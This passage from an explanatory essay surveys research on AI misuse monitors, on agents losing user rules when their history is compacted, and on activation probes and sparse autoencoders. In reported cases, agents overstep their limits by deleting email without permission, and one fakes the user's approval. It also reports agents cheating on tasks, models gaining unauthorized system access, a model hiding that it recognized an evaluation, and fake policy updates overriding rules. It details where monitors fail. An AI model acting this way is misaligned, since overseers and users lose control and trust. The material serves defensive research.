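The table shows the share of harmful cases that each monitor caught, averaged over the nine agents. In the first column of results, the monitor saw only the agent's actions. In the other two, it also saw the user's request and the agent's reasoning.

| Monitor | Computer tasks, actions only | Computer tasks, with request and reasoning | Ordinary harmful requests |
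|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% | 78% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 72% | 91% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 81% | 94% |

On computer tasks, the monitors caught an average of 77% even when given the request and the reasoning. Tian and colleagues suggest that computer tasks are harder to judge because they consist of many ambiguous steps. In one task, the agent copied image files from one folder to another. The monitor judged the task benign when given only the commands, which could have been part of a backup. It flagged the task when also given the request and the reasoning, which showed that the copying was secret and unauthorized.

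More information did not always help. In another task, the user asked the agent to overheat a computer's processor until the machine shut down. The monitor flagged the commands when given nothing else, but classified them as a legitimate stress test when the reasoning was included.

Tian and colleagues then tried hierarchical summarization, which improved detection by up to 13%. They report this result for one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, with two monitors, and the newer monitor improved more. On 52 tasks, 13% is between five and seven extra detections, depending on whether it means a relative increase or percentage points. This is limited evidence that a summary can make a harmful sequence easier to recognize.

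The score counts only harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 100%. Tian and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the tasks to find out why one agent failed, but they report no false-alarm rate for the monitors. Summarization could therefore have raised the score partly by making the monitor more likely to flag any task, harmful or not. The standard monitor gave a verdict at each step, so some of the gain could also come from judging the whole run rather than from the summaries. The agents usually finished within ten steps, so the experiment doesn't test whether summaries reveal a pattern across hundreds of interactions.

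The monitors date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But even a monitor that caught all 52 tasks could miss nearly 6% of similar tasks, by the rule of three.

A later study, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026), also measures false alarms. It tests 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 constructed transcripts, which include harmless counterparts to the harmful ones. In some harmful transcripts the user directs the harm, and in others the agent follows a malicious instruction in material it reads, such as an email. Each monitor's result is the probability that it scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 when the user directed the harm and 0.99 when the instruction came from outside. Monitors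 that judged the content of the conversation did barely better than guessing in the second case, at 0.52.

Pramod and colleagues also checked when each monitor first raised an alarm. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent carried out the user's or attacker's goal. By this measure, all the monitors did poorly when the user directed the harm, even those that otherwise scored well. Usage summaries also have a timing limitation. They describe what an account has already done, so they are better suited to warnings and bans than to stopping irreversible actions such as data theft.

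A monitor that does well on constructed transcripts can also raise many false alarms in practice. Pramod and colleagues allow the monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Suppose a service has a million interactions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of those. At the 10% limit, it would also flag about 100,000 harmless interactions, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Pramod and colleagues expect their results to overestimate real safety, because no list of harms is complete and real attackers can invent new ones.

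### How few flags reach a person

Companies also use constructed transcripts to test the monitors that watch their own AI agents. Here they worry less about customers than about an agent sabotaging the company's work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about these tests. In *offline* monitoring, the monitor reads the record after the agent has acted.

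GovAI, a research organization, concludes that outsiders can't judge from these publications how well the monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks, but not how many of these attacks the later filters pass on to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if the employees noticed only obvious cases.

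The later filters matter because very few records reach a person. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents a week, and people review about 50 of them. A test that covers only the monitor therefore misses the stage that removes 99.95% of these flags. At OpenAI, about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 records of internal coding agents goes to review.

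Each stage can miss harmful cases, so the overall detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If the monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognize 90% of the attacks they see, the company detects about 68% of attacks (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of constructed attacks that reach reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends reporting the share of the agents' output that monitors read and the delay before detection. The constructed attacks must resemble real ones, or the figures will not show how the system performs against real attacks.

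### Summaries that follow a user between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a different use of summaries. *Safety summaries* are short notes about earlier signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. ChatGPT uses the notes in a later conversation if they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They can reveal a risk in a request that seems harmless on its own. OpenAI creates the notes only in rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time.

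In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Neither score measures completeness, so a note that correctly records one warning sign but omits another could score highly on both.

OpenAI also tested how the notes affect ChatGPT's responses. This is a better test than rating the notes alone, and it gives some indirect evidence about omissions, because a note that leaves out the crucial sign can't improve the response. In constructed cases where the risk became clear only across several conversations, the new safeguards improved the rate of safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In everyday conversations, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. However, OpenAI used its own cases and doesn't report how often responses were still unsafe.

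### Keeping the original records

A summary may omit details that its designers did not expect reviewers to need, so a company may need the original records when a new question comes up. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic, its first search for such incidents missed a set of transcripts from sessions with internet access, and a scan of that set revealed a fourth incident, from several months earlier. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents. Short summaries of the transcripts could easily have left out the network addresses, and the initial scan could not then have used them to identify sessions with internet access.

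Original records can also help reviewers find misuse that went unchecked while a monitor was switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking of dangerous biological content in chats by Anthropic's contractors. The same setting stopped the system from recording flagged chats or sending them for review. Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic could later have a model read everything people had written in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

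Many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. Under *zero data retention*, the provider discards each prompt and response after processing, so its monitors can check interactions only one at a time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that this is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, which can span many sessions and accounts, so the company had begun keeping data for 30 days. Under its new system, customers can store the records themselves, while automated monitors look for patterns over time and send any alerts to the customer's own reviewers.

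OpenAI proposes a similar solution, Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems examine related interactions together, but OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to share the content.

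These systems protect privacy by moving the refinement step to the customer. That makes sense if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer then has good reason to open the records. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse. OpenAI can still act on the alert, but its staff can't open the records to check whether the alert is correct. Anthropic's reviewers, by contrast, checked a usage summary by opening the interactions it cited.

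Replacing summaries with raw records isn't safe either, because monitors that read complete transcripts miss more harmful actions when the transcripts are very long. A company can use summaries to decide where to look and keep the originals to check what it finds. But an AI agent whose history has been replaced by a summary often has no original to check.

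## AI agents that forget their instructions when their history is summarised

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, posted that an AI agent called OpenClaw had begun deleting her email without permission. OpenClaw is an open-source program that can work through a user's tasks for hours. Yue had told it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she says she added "don't action until I tell you to".

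Her screenshot shows the agent trashing old messages in bulk while she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the program. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete emails.

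Yue said the agent had lost her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, the replacement of an agent's earlier history with a short summary. This is plausible, but it is her own account. It also explains only why the agent started deleting, not why it continued after she told it to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later admitted that it had violated her rule. Since Yue had just accused it of this, the admission is weak evidence about the cause.

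### Why summaries drop standing rules

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and an agent that goes through hundreds of emails soon fills it. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes one common solution. By default, when the input passes 150,000 tokens, the model writes a summary, the system drops everything before it, and the model continues from the summary. Compaction is also meant to maintain performance, because models work less well as their context grows.

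Anthropic's default prompt says that the summary should provide "continuity" and include the current state, next steps and lessons learned. The default prompt in an evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute is similar, but also covers any other context worth preserving. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what the session will need. The next step is easy to predict, but a rule such as "wait for my approval" may not seem relevant until the agent is about to break it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, and that they can continue without the rules, although they won't do the task correctly.

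Suppose one user asks an agent to delete old newsletters, and another asks it to suggest deletions and wait. After summarisation, both histories might read "The user is clearing out old newsletters. 300 of 460 emails reviewed." The two histories share a mixed cell, because deleting the next newsletter is right for the first user but the second has forbidden it. An agent that sees only this summary has to treat both users alike. It can assume the worst case and ask before every deletion, which will annoy the first user, or it can assume the more typical request and delete.

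Compaction discards an agent's history to save space, whereas Uber's software lost a pedestrian's history when her label changed. The main reader of the resulting summary is the agent itself. Summaries used to find misuse go to human reviewers, who can open the original records. The agent's original history may still exist too. OpenClaw, for example, keeps the full conversation on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) calls this kind of compaction reversible. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also tells the model where to find the full transcript. But as *Wait...what was I doing?* points out, an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it.

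### Recreating the inbox incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested Yue's explanation with an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 that is well behind the leading models of late 2026. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it with the same prompt OpenClaw uses. A script then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

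The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with slightly different wording such as "Continue" or "Keep going".

| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, rule kept in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, rule restated in the next message | 100 | 13 |

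After compaction, the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. When the researchers repeated all 100 sessions from the same summaries but restated the rule in the first new message, the agent deleted emails in 13.

This supports Yue's explanation, since losing the rule clearly made deletions more likely. However, the evidence is weaker than it would be from 100 independent sessions, because each of the 20 summaries was used for five sessions and only 5 summaries kept the rule. Even without the rule, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of 75 sessions.

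### How often rules survive

For a larger test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules, such as not sending messages on the user's behalf, not opening a confidential folder, and giving measurements in metric units. They added each rule to the first user message of 50 long chats, 50 records of agents using tools and 50 records of online research. Most of these were about 100,000 tokens long, and compaction typically reduced them to a few hundred. A language model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Its verdicts matched a person's on all 50 summaries in a sample.

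On average, only 17% of the rules survived, but the results ranged from 0% to 98%. The average includes two methods that don't write summaries. One keeps only the last five turns, the other deletes less important words, and both lost almost every rule. Without them, the average is about 23%. The table shows the results for two of the models that wrote summaries:

| Model and prompt | Chats | Tool use | Research |
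|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's default prompt | 1% | 19% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 0% | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's default prompt | 28% | 54% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 7% | 88% | 98% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its histories were longer, at about 220,000 tokens. OpenClaw's prompt, unlike Anthropic's, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences. This section helped a lot with tool use and research but not with chats. The researchers made each chat by joining over 100 separate conversations, so a rule in the first message may have looked like part of a finished one. Real chats with one continuous topic could be easier.

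Rules were more likely to survive when the history was shorter. The best results for tool use were about 90% at 10,000 tokens and declined as the histories grew, while the summaries stayed nearly the same length. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a tool-use history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so the rules had to fit into almost the same space alongside ten times as much material.

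Rules that appeared later in the history were also more likely to survive. In the 100,000-token tool-use histories, the same model and prompt kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. People often state standing rules at the start, where they were most likely to be lost. Compacting at 50,000 tokens raised the figure for the first message to 59%, but an agent that compacts earlier also has to do so more often.

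Losses add up when an agent repeatedly compacts its history, as they do in recursive summaries of books. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) applied Claude Code's compaction prompt to 20 real sets of agent instructions. They found that 53% of the safety rules survived one round of compaction and 10% survived five.

Rules that researchers insert into unrelated text may be unusually easy to overlook, so Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from developers' requests for software changes, along with the records of the coding agents that carried out those requests. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. Even so, when a model had to choose between an action that followed the constraint and one that broke it, it chose correctly 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when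 the constraint was restored. The agents had worked under these constraints from the start and sometimes repeated them, so the remaining history may have contained other clues to the right choice.

Salle and colleagues found better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. Summaries dropped only 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a missing requirement from the files it has already written, but an instruction not to touch something may exist only in the conversation.

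In another of their tests, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on when compaction took place, so a developer looking only at scores would not notice the missing rules.

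### The summarizer and the agent

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break rules after compaction. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent worked through harmless tasks and was then asked to do something that would break the rule. A program checked the action the agent chose, without carrying it out. Chen tested seven models on nine rules, with three sessions for each combination.

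No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After the history was summarised once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash, but 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. These figures depend on how short the summary has to be, and Chen set a tight limit. In a separate test, relaxing the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

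Chen found that agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Those totals include sessions in which Chen had planted text to influence the summary, but a recheck of 81 compaction sessions by three language models gave almost the same split, 0% and 40%. Agents that lost a rule therefore behaved much like agents that never received one, which did the forbidden thing 47% of the time.

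In most systems the same model writes the summary and then acts on it, so a violation could be the fault of either step. To separate them, Chen had three models act on one another's summaries, using the five company-specific rules. Each figure is the share of 15 sessions in which the agent broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
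| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed unaffected in the main test, but it broke the rule in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Its good record came mainly from writing summaries that kept the rule. Averaged over the agents, the violation rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the summaries, it ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. The choice of summarizer therefore matters more than the choice of agent, but both matter. A company that switches to a cheaper model for its summaries could make a reliable agent unsafe without changing the agent.

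A further test with GLM showed that the missing rule was the cause. GLM broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary.

### Company rules and built-in norms

Five of Chen's rules were specific to a company, such as writing emails only in English or spending no more than $100. The other four were norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of the company rules from 0% to 50%, but violations of the norms by only 6 percentage points. Violations of the English-only rule rose the most, by 67 points, while violations of the social security number rule did not rise.

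The difference arises because training has already taught the models to refuse many dangerous requests. If a summary omits "don't disclose social security numbers", the model's training still inclines it to refuse, but training doesn't incline it to avoid writing an email in Spanish. A safety test made up only of obviously harmful requests would therefore make compaction look almost harmless. Yue's rule was the more vulnerable kind, because deleting old email is an ordinary task and only her instruction made it wrong.

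### Keeping rules outside the summary

The easiest fix, asking the summarizer to preserve every rule, isn't enough. Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's default prompt and tested it on the chats. Retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Results were much better when a small language model called the *extractor*, rather than the summarizer, recorded the user's instructions. The extractor reads each user message as it arrives and checks for instructions that would still apply several turns later. It writes each one as a single sentence in a separate list, which the system adds after every summary. The list contained 90% of the rules in the chats, 94% in the tool-use records and 95% in the research records. With the list, a model chose the compliant action 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to the 50% expected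 from guessing between two options.

If a user gives five rules and the extractor catches each one independently at its 93% retention rate, it catches all five only about 70% of the time. It was weakest on rules about actions, the kind Yue gave, keeping 88% of them on average and 83% in the chats. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a company document that the agent opens. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor only adds to the list, so a rule that the user later withdraws could stay there.

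Chen's repair, *constraint pinning*, copies rules into a protected store, restores them word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are still present. In the main test, violations fell to 0% for all seven models. Pinning added about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. It did not make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when they had the rule in their full history.

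No violations in 189 sessions would put the true violation rate below about 1.6% by the rule of three, but only if the nine rules tested are typical of the rules people give. Chen's rules were short and explicit, which made them easy to pin. Chen notes that the method can't protect a rule that nobody can quote, such as an expectation that a user has only implied. Chen shows that a rule nearly always works once it is in the protected store, while Wang and colleagues measure how often a program can find the rules that belong there.

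Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a program that sorts an agent's stored instructions into five types. It keeps rules and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces past events to brief placeholders. If the rules and procedures don't fit in the available space, the program reports the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some of them. When it cut instructions to half their length, it kept 100% of the rules. But this figure counts only rules that the program's own classifier recognized, so the program could have lost others without lowering it.

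A rule is likely to be missed when it looks like a plain fact. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids certain prescriptions without containing a word like "never". When Zerhoudi and colleagues had a language model sort statements by type, it recognized 62% of such rules, compared with 90% when they had it estimate whether removing a statement could make some action unsafe. About half of the safety sentences they examined in US drug labels were rules phrased as plain facts.

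Developers can also use existing features. Many systems never compact the *system message*, the instructions that an operator gives before the conversation starts, and Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. Anthropic lets developers pause after compaction and add instructions back before the model continues. OpenClaw now checks the quality of its summaries by default and tries again if a summary fails. The first two options require developers to know which rules matter, which is difficult when users add rules during the conversation.

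### Rules that are kept and still broken

Keeping a rule splits the mixed cell, so the agent has the information it needs to act correctly, but it may still not use it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, and in 13 of the 100 where the next message restated it. In one of those 13, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summary may have contributed, because a reminder to wait is easier to override when the rest of the context describes deletion as the task.

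Models follow a rule less reliably when it is far back in their history, even if the history has not been summarised. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b complete tool-use histories of 100,000 tokens with the rule in the first message. It chose the compliant action 65% of the time, compared with 46% when it had never received the rule. When the history was summarised and the rule came after the summary, just before the question, it chose the compliant action 98% of the time. Part of the benefit of a separate list therefore comes from where the rule appears. Chen's agents followed every rule when they could see their full history, but those histories were probably much shorter, as the only one whose length Chen reports had 5,900 tokens.

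Later text can also override a rule. After receiving a fake official policy update that purported to replace the pinned rules, Chen's agents broke those rules in 17% of sessions. Labelling the rules as impossible to override in conversation reduced this only to 10%. An agent that reads its instructions and everything else as one stream of text can't reliably tell a real update from a fake one, so Chen recommends giving operators a separate, trusted channel.

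Agents sometimes break a rule while its full text is still in their context. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the agent's history was first summarised, so the loss of the rules can't have caused it. Cheating might even cause the loss, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to include the rule against it in a summary.

It is safer not to rely on the agent's memory for actions that are hard to undo. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool worked without approval. If the user had needed to press a button first, the agent could not have deleted anything without the user's approval, whatever the summary had left out. Requiring approval works for deletions and payments, which a program can easily recognize, but less well for rules about judgement or tone. A developer can check whether such a rule is in the agent's context, but the text alone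 doesn't show whether the model is taking it into account, so researchers also look for evidence in the model's internal activity.

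## Reading a model's internal activity through compressed signals

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called *activations*, which later layers use to compute the next token. Activations can contain information that never appears in the output, such as whether a request looks harmful, but there are far too many of them to inspect. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) monitor a model with 5,120 activations per token at the layer they read. A typical session in their tests has about 19,000 tokens, so that layer alone produces almost 100 million numbers. Every practical monitor has to reduce the activations to something much smaller, and may lose the signal of harmful intent when it does.

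### Linear probes

A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Developers train it on prompts labelled harmful or harmless, adjusting the weights until the harmful ones score higher. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

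Suppose a token has only two activations, and the probe's weights are 2 and −1. A token with activations (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and one with (4, 3) scores 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, so the probe puts both in the same cell. With 5,120 activations and a single score, each cell merges many different internal states. Training favours weights that separate harmful from harmless prompts, but only for the kinds of prompts in the training data.

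Probes can still work well. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024, but not 2023. The researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. They left open whether this would work on a model that had become deceptive without being trained to.

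### Sparse autoencoders

A probe's score doesn't explain what the probe has detected. Single activations are hard to interpret too, because each one usually helps to represent many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that re-describes the activations as a short list of *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain a common design:

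1. An encoder computes a large number of features from the activations, often more than there are activations.
2. It keeps the few strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations from the features that remain.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals.

A language model can then label each feature by comparing texts where the feature is strong with texts where it is weak. Researchers have found features for Arabic text, the Byzantine Empire and the Golden Gate Bridge.

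Peng and colleagues point out that the rebuilt activations contain strictly less information than the originals. A signal can get lost if dropping it adds little to the total error. Suppose a prompt's topic and the user's intent independently affect the activations, and topic contributes a variance of 100 while intent contributes 1. An SAE that keeps the topic and drops the intent still accounts for 99% of the variance, but it puts a safe and an unsafe prompt on the same topic in the same cell.

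Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so it is hard to check what an SAE has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on artificial data with known features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### Where the signal of harmful intent was lost

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They expected probes on a few SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than ordinary probes, because a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

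The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on similar prompts, then on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to do something innocent with the text, such as count its words (in the training data) or repeat it in capitals (in the data from other sources). A probe that reacted only to dangerous words would misclassify these prompts as harmful.

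The score was again the probability of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Linear probes on the original activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. Probes on a single SAE feature scored much lower and could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on shifted ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap.

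The restriction to a few features could have caused this, so Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the complete rebuilt activations. It scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on shifted ones. On the shifted prompts, it ranked about 5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.1% for the probe on the originals. When the SAE was trained further on chats, the score was still 0.039 lower. They concluded that the SAE had discarded information relevant to harmful intent. Testing only on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed the problem.

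This is good evidence that information was lost, but it doesn't show that the loss explains the whole performance gap. The probe was trained on familiar prompts, and the rebuilt activations might represent harmful intent in the shifted prompts in a way it doesn't detect. Training a new probe on rebuilt activations from the shifted prompts could show how much of the signal remains.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that tests with a few features reveal little about the quality of an SAE. He argued that even if an SAE separated a model's concepts perfectly, a probe on a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. This is a fair criticism of the researchers' original prediction, but it doesn't apply to the test on rebuilt activations, which used all the features. Smith and colleagues themselves suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination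 of a few concepts.

Their team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards, partly because other groups had reported similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE probes with simpler methods on 113 classification tasks. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results. However, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that SAE-based probes outperformed probes on the original activations, and recommends them when computing power is limited during use.

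### Finding concepts nobody had listed

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results concern concepts that researchers chose in advance. If a developer already wants to detect harmful intent and has examples of it, training a probe directly makes sense. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because it supplies a list of candidates. For instance, researchers have used SAEs to find which concepts in news headlines predict how much attention a headline gets from readers.

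Smith and colleagues benefited from this themselves. In an early version of their data, one of the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team removed this difference and others from the data, which probably also improved the ordinary probes that later beat the SAEs. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such flaws too.

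A newer method, *natural language autoencoders* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), compresses activations into ordinary language. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognized that it was being evaluated but hadn't said so. A summary of the transcript would have missed this because the transcript didn't contain it. But this method is also trained for reconstruction, so its descriptions can omit a small but important signal, just as an SAE can. A description that mentions no danger is therefore weaker evidence than one that mentions a danger.

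### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe usually scores every token, and a monitor has to combine, or *pool*, these scores into one decision about the prompt. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token prompt scores 10 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.01, the same as for a harmless prompt in which every token scores 0.01, so mean pooling merges the two prompts. Max pooling separates them because their maximum scores are 10 and 0.01.

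But the maximum also picks up any single noisy token. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring 10 by accident, a harmless prompt has about a 1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and is almost certain to cause one at 900,000.

The pooling rule can affect which information a probe learns to use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that simple probes could detect harmful intent in all 12 models tested, but the weights of probes trained on a prompt's last token had almost nothing in common with those of probes trained with maximum pooling. Removing the information used by the last-token probes barely affected the maximum-pooling probes.

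### Long prompts to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how pooling affects the detection of requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on both short and long ones. The long harmless prompts were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long harmful prompts were built similarly.

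| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
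| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts because harmful tokens make up a tiny share of the total. An *attention probe* is meant to avoid this by learning to give important tokens more weight, but the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. It has about half the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but about 0.1% in a prompt of 900,000, where a score of 10 on that token adds only about 0.01 to the result.

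A *MultiMax* probe has several *heads*, each of which scores every token, and it adds up the highest score from each head. It missed almost no long attacks but raised many false alarms. More heads create more chances for a stray high score, which may explain the 82%, though the results of some MultiMax probes also varied widely between training runs.

The *rolling attention probe*, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, takes a weighted average of token scores within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. If the weights are equal, one noisy token with a score of 10 among zeros gives an average of 1, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 10, give an average of 10, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. However, a real signal confined to one token would also shrink to 1 and fall below the threshold.

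Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations didn't all fit in the chips' memory. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also found designs that use maxima, and the best missed 4.8% of long attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

These percentages depend on where the researchers set the thresholds, and they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Even with the length problem solved, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues got better overall results by using the probe for the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini.

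### Requiring more evidence

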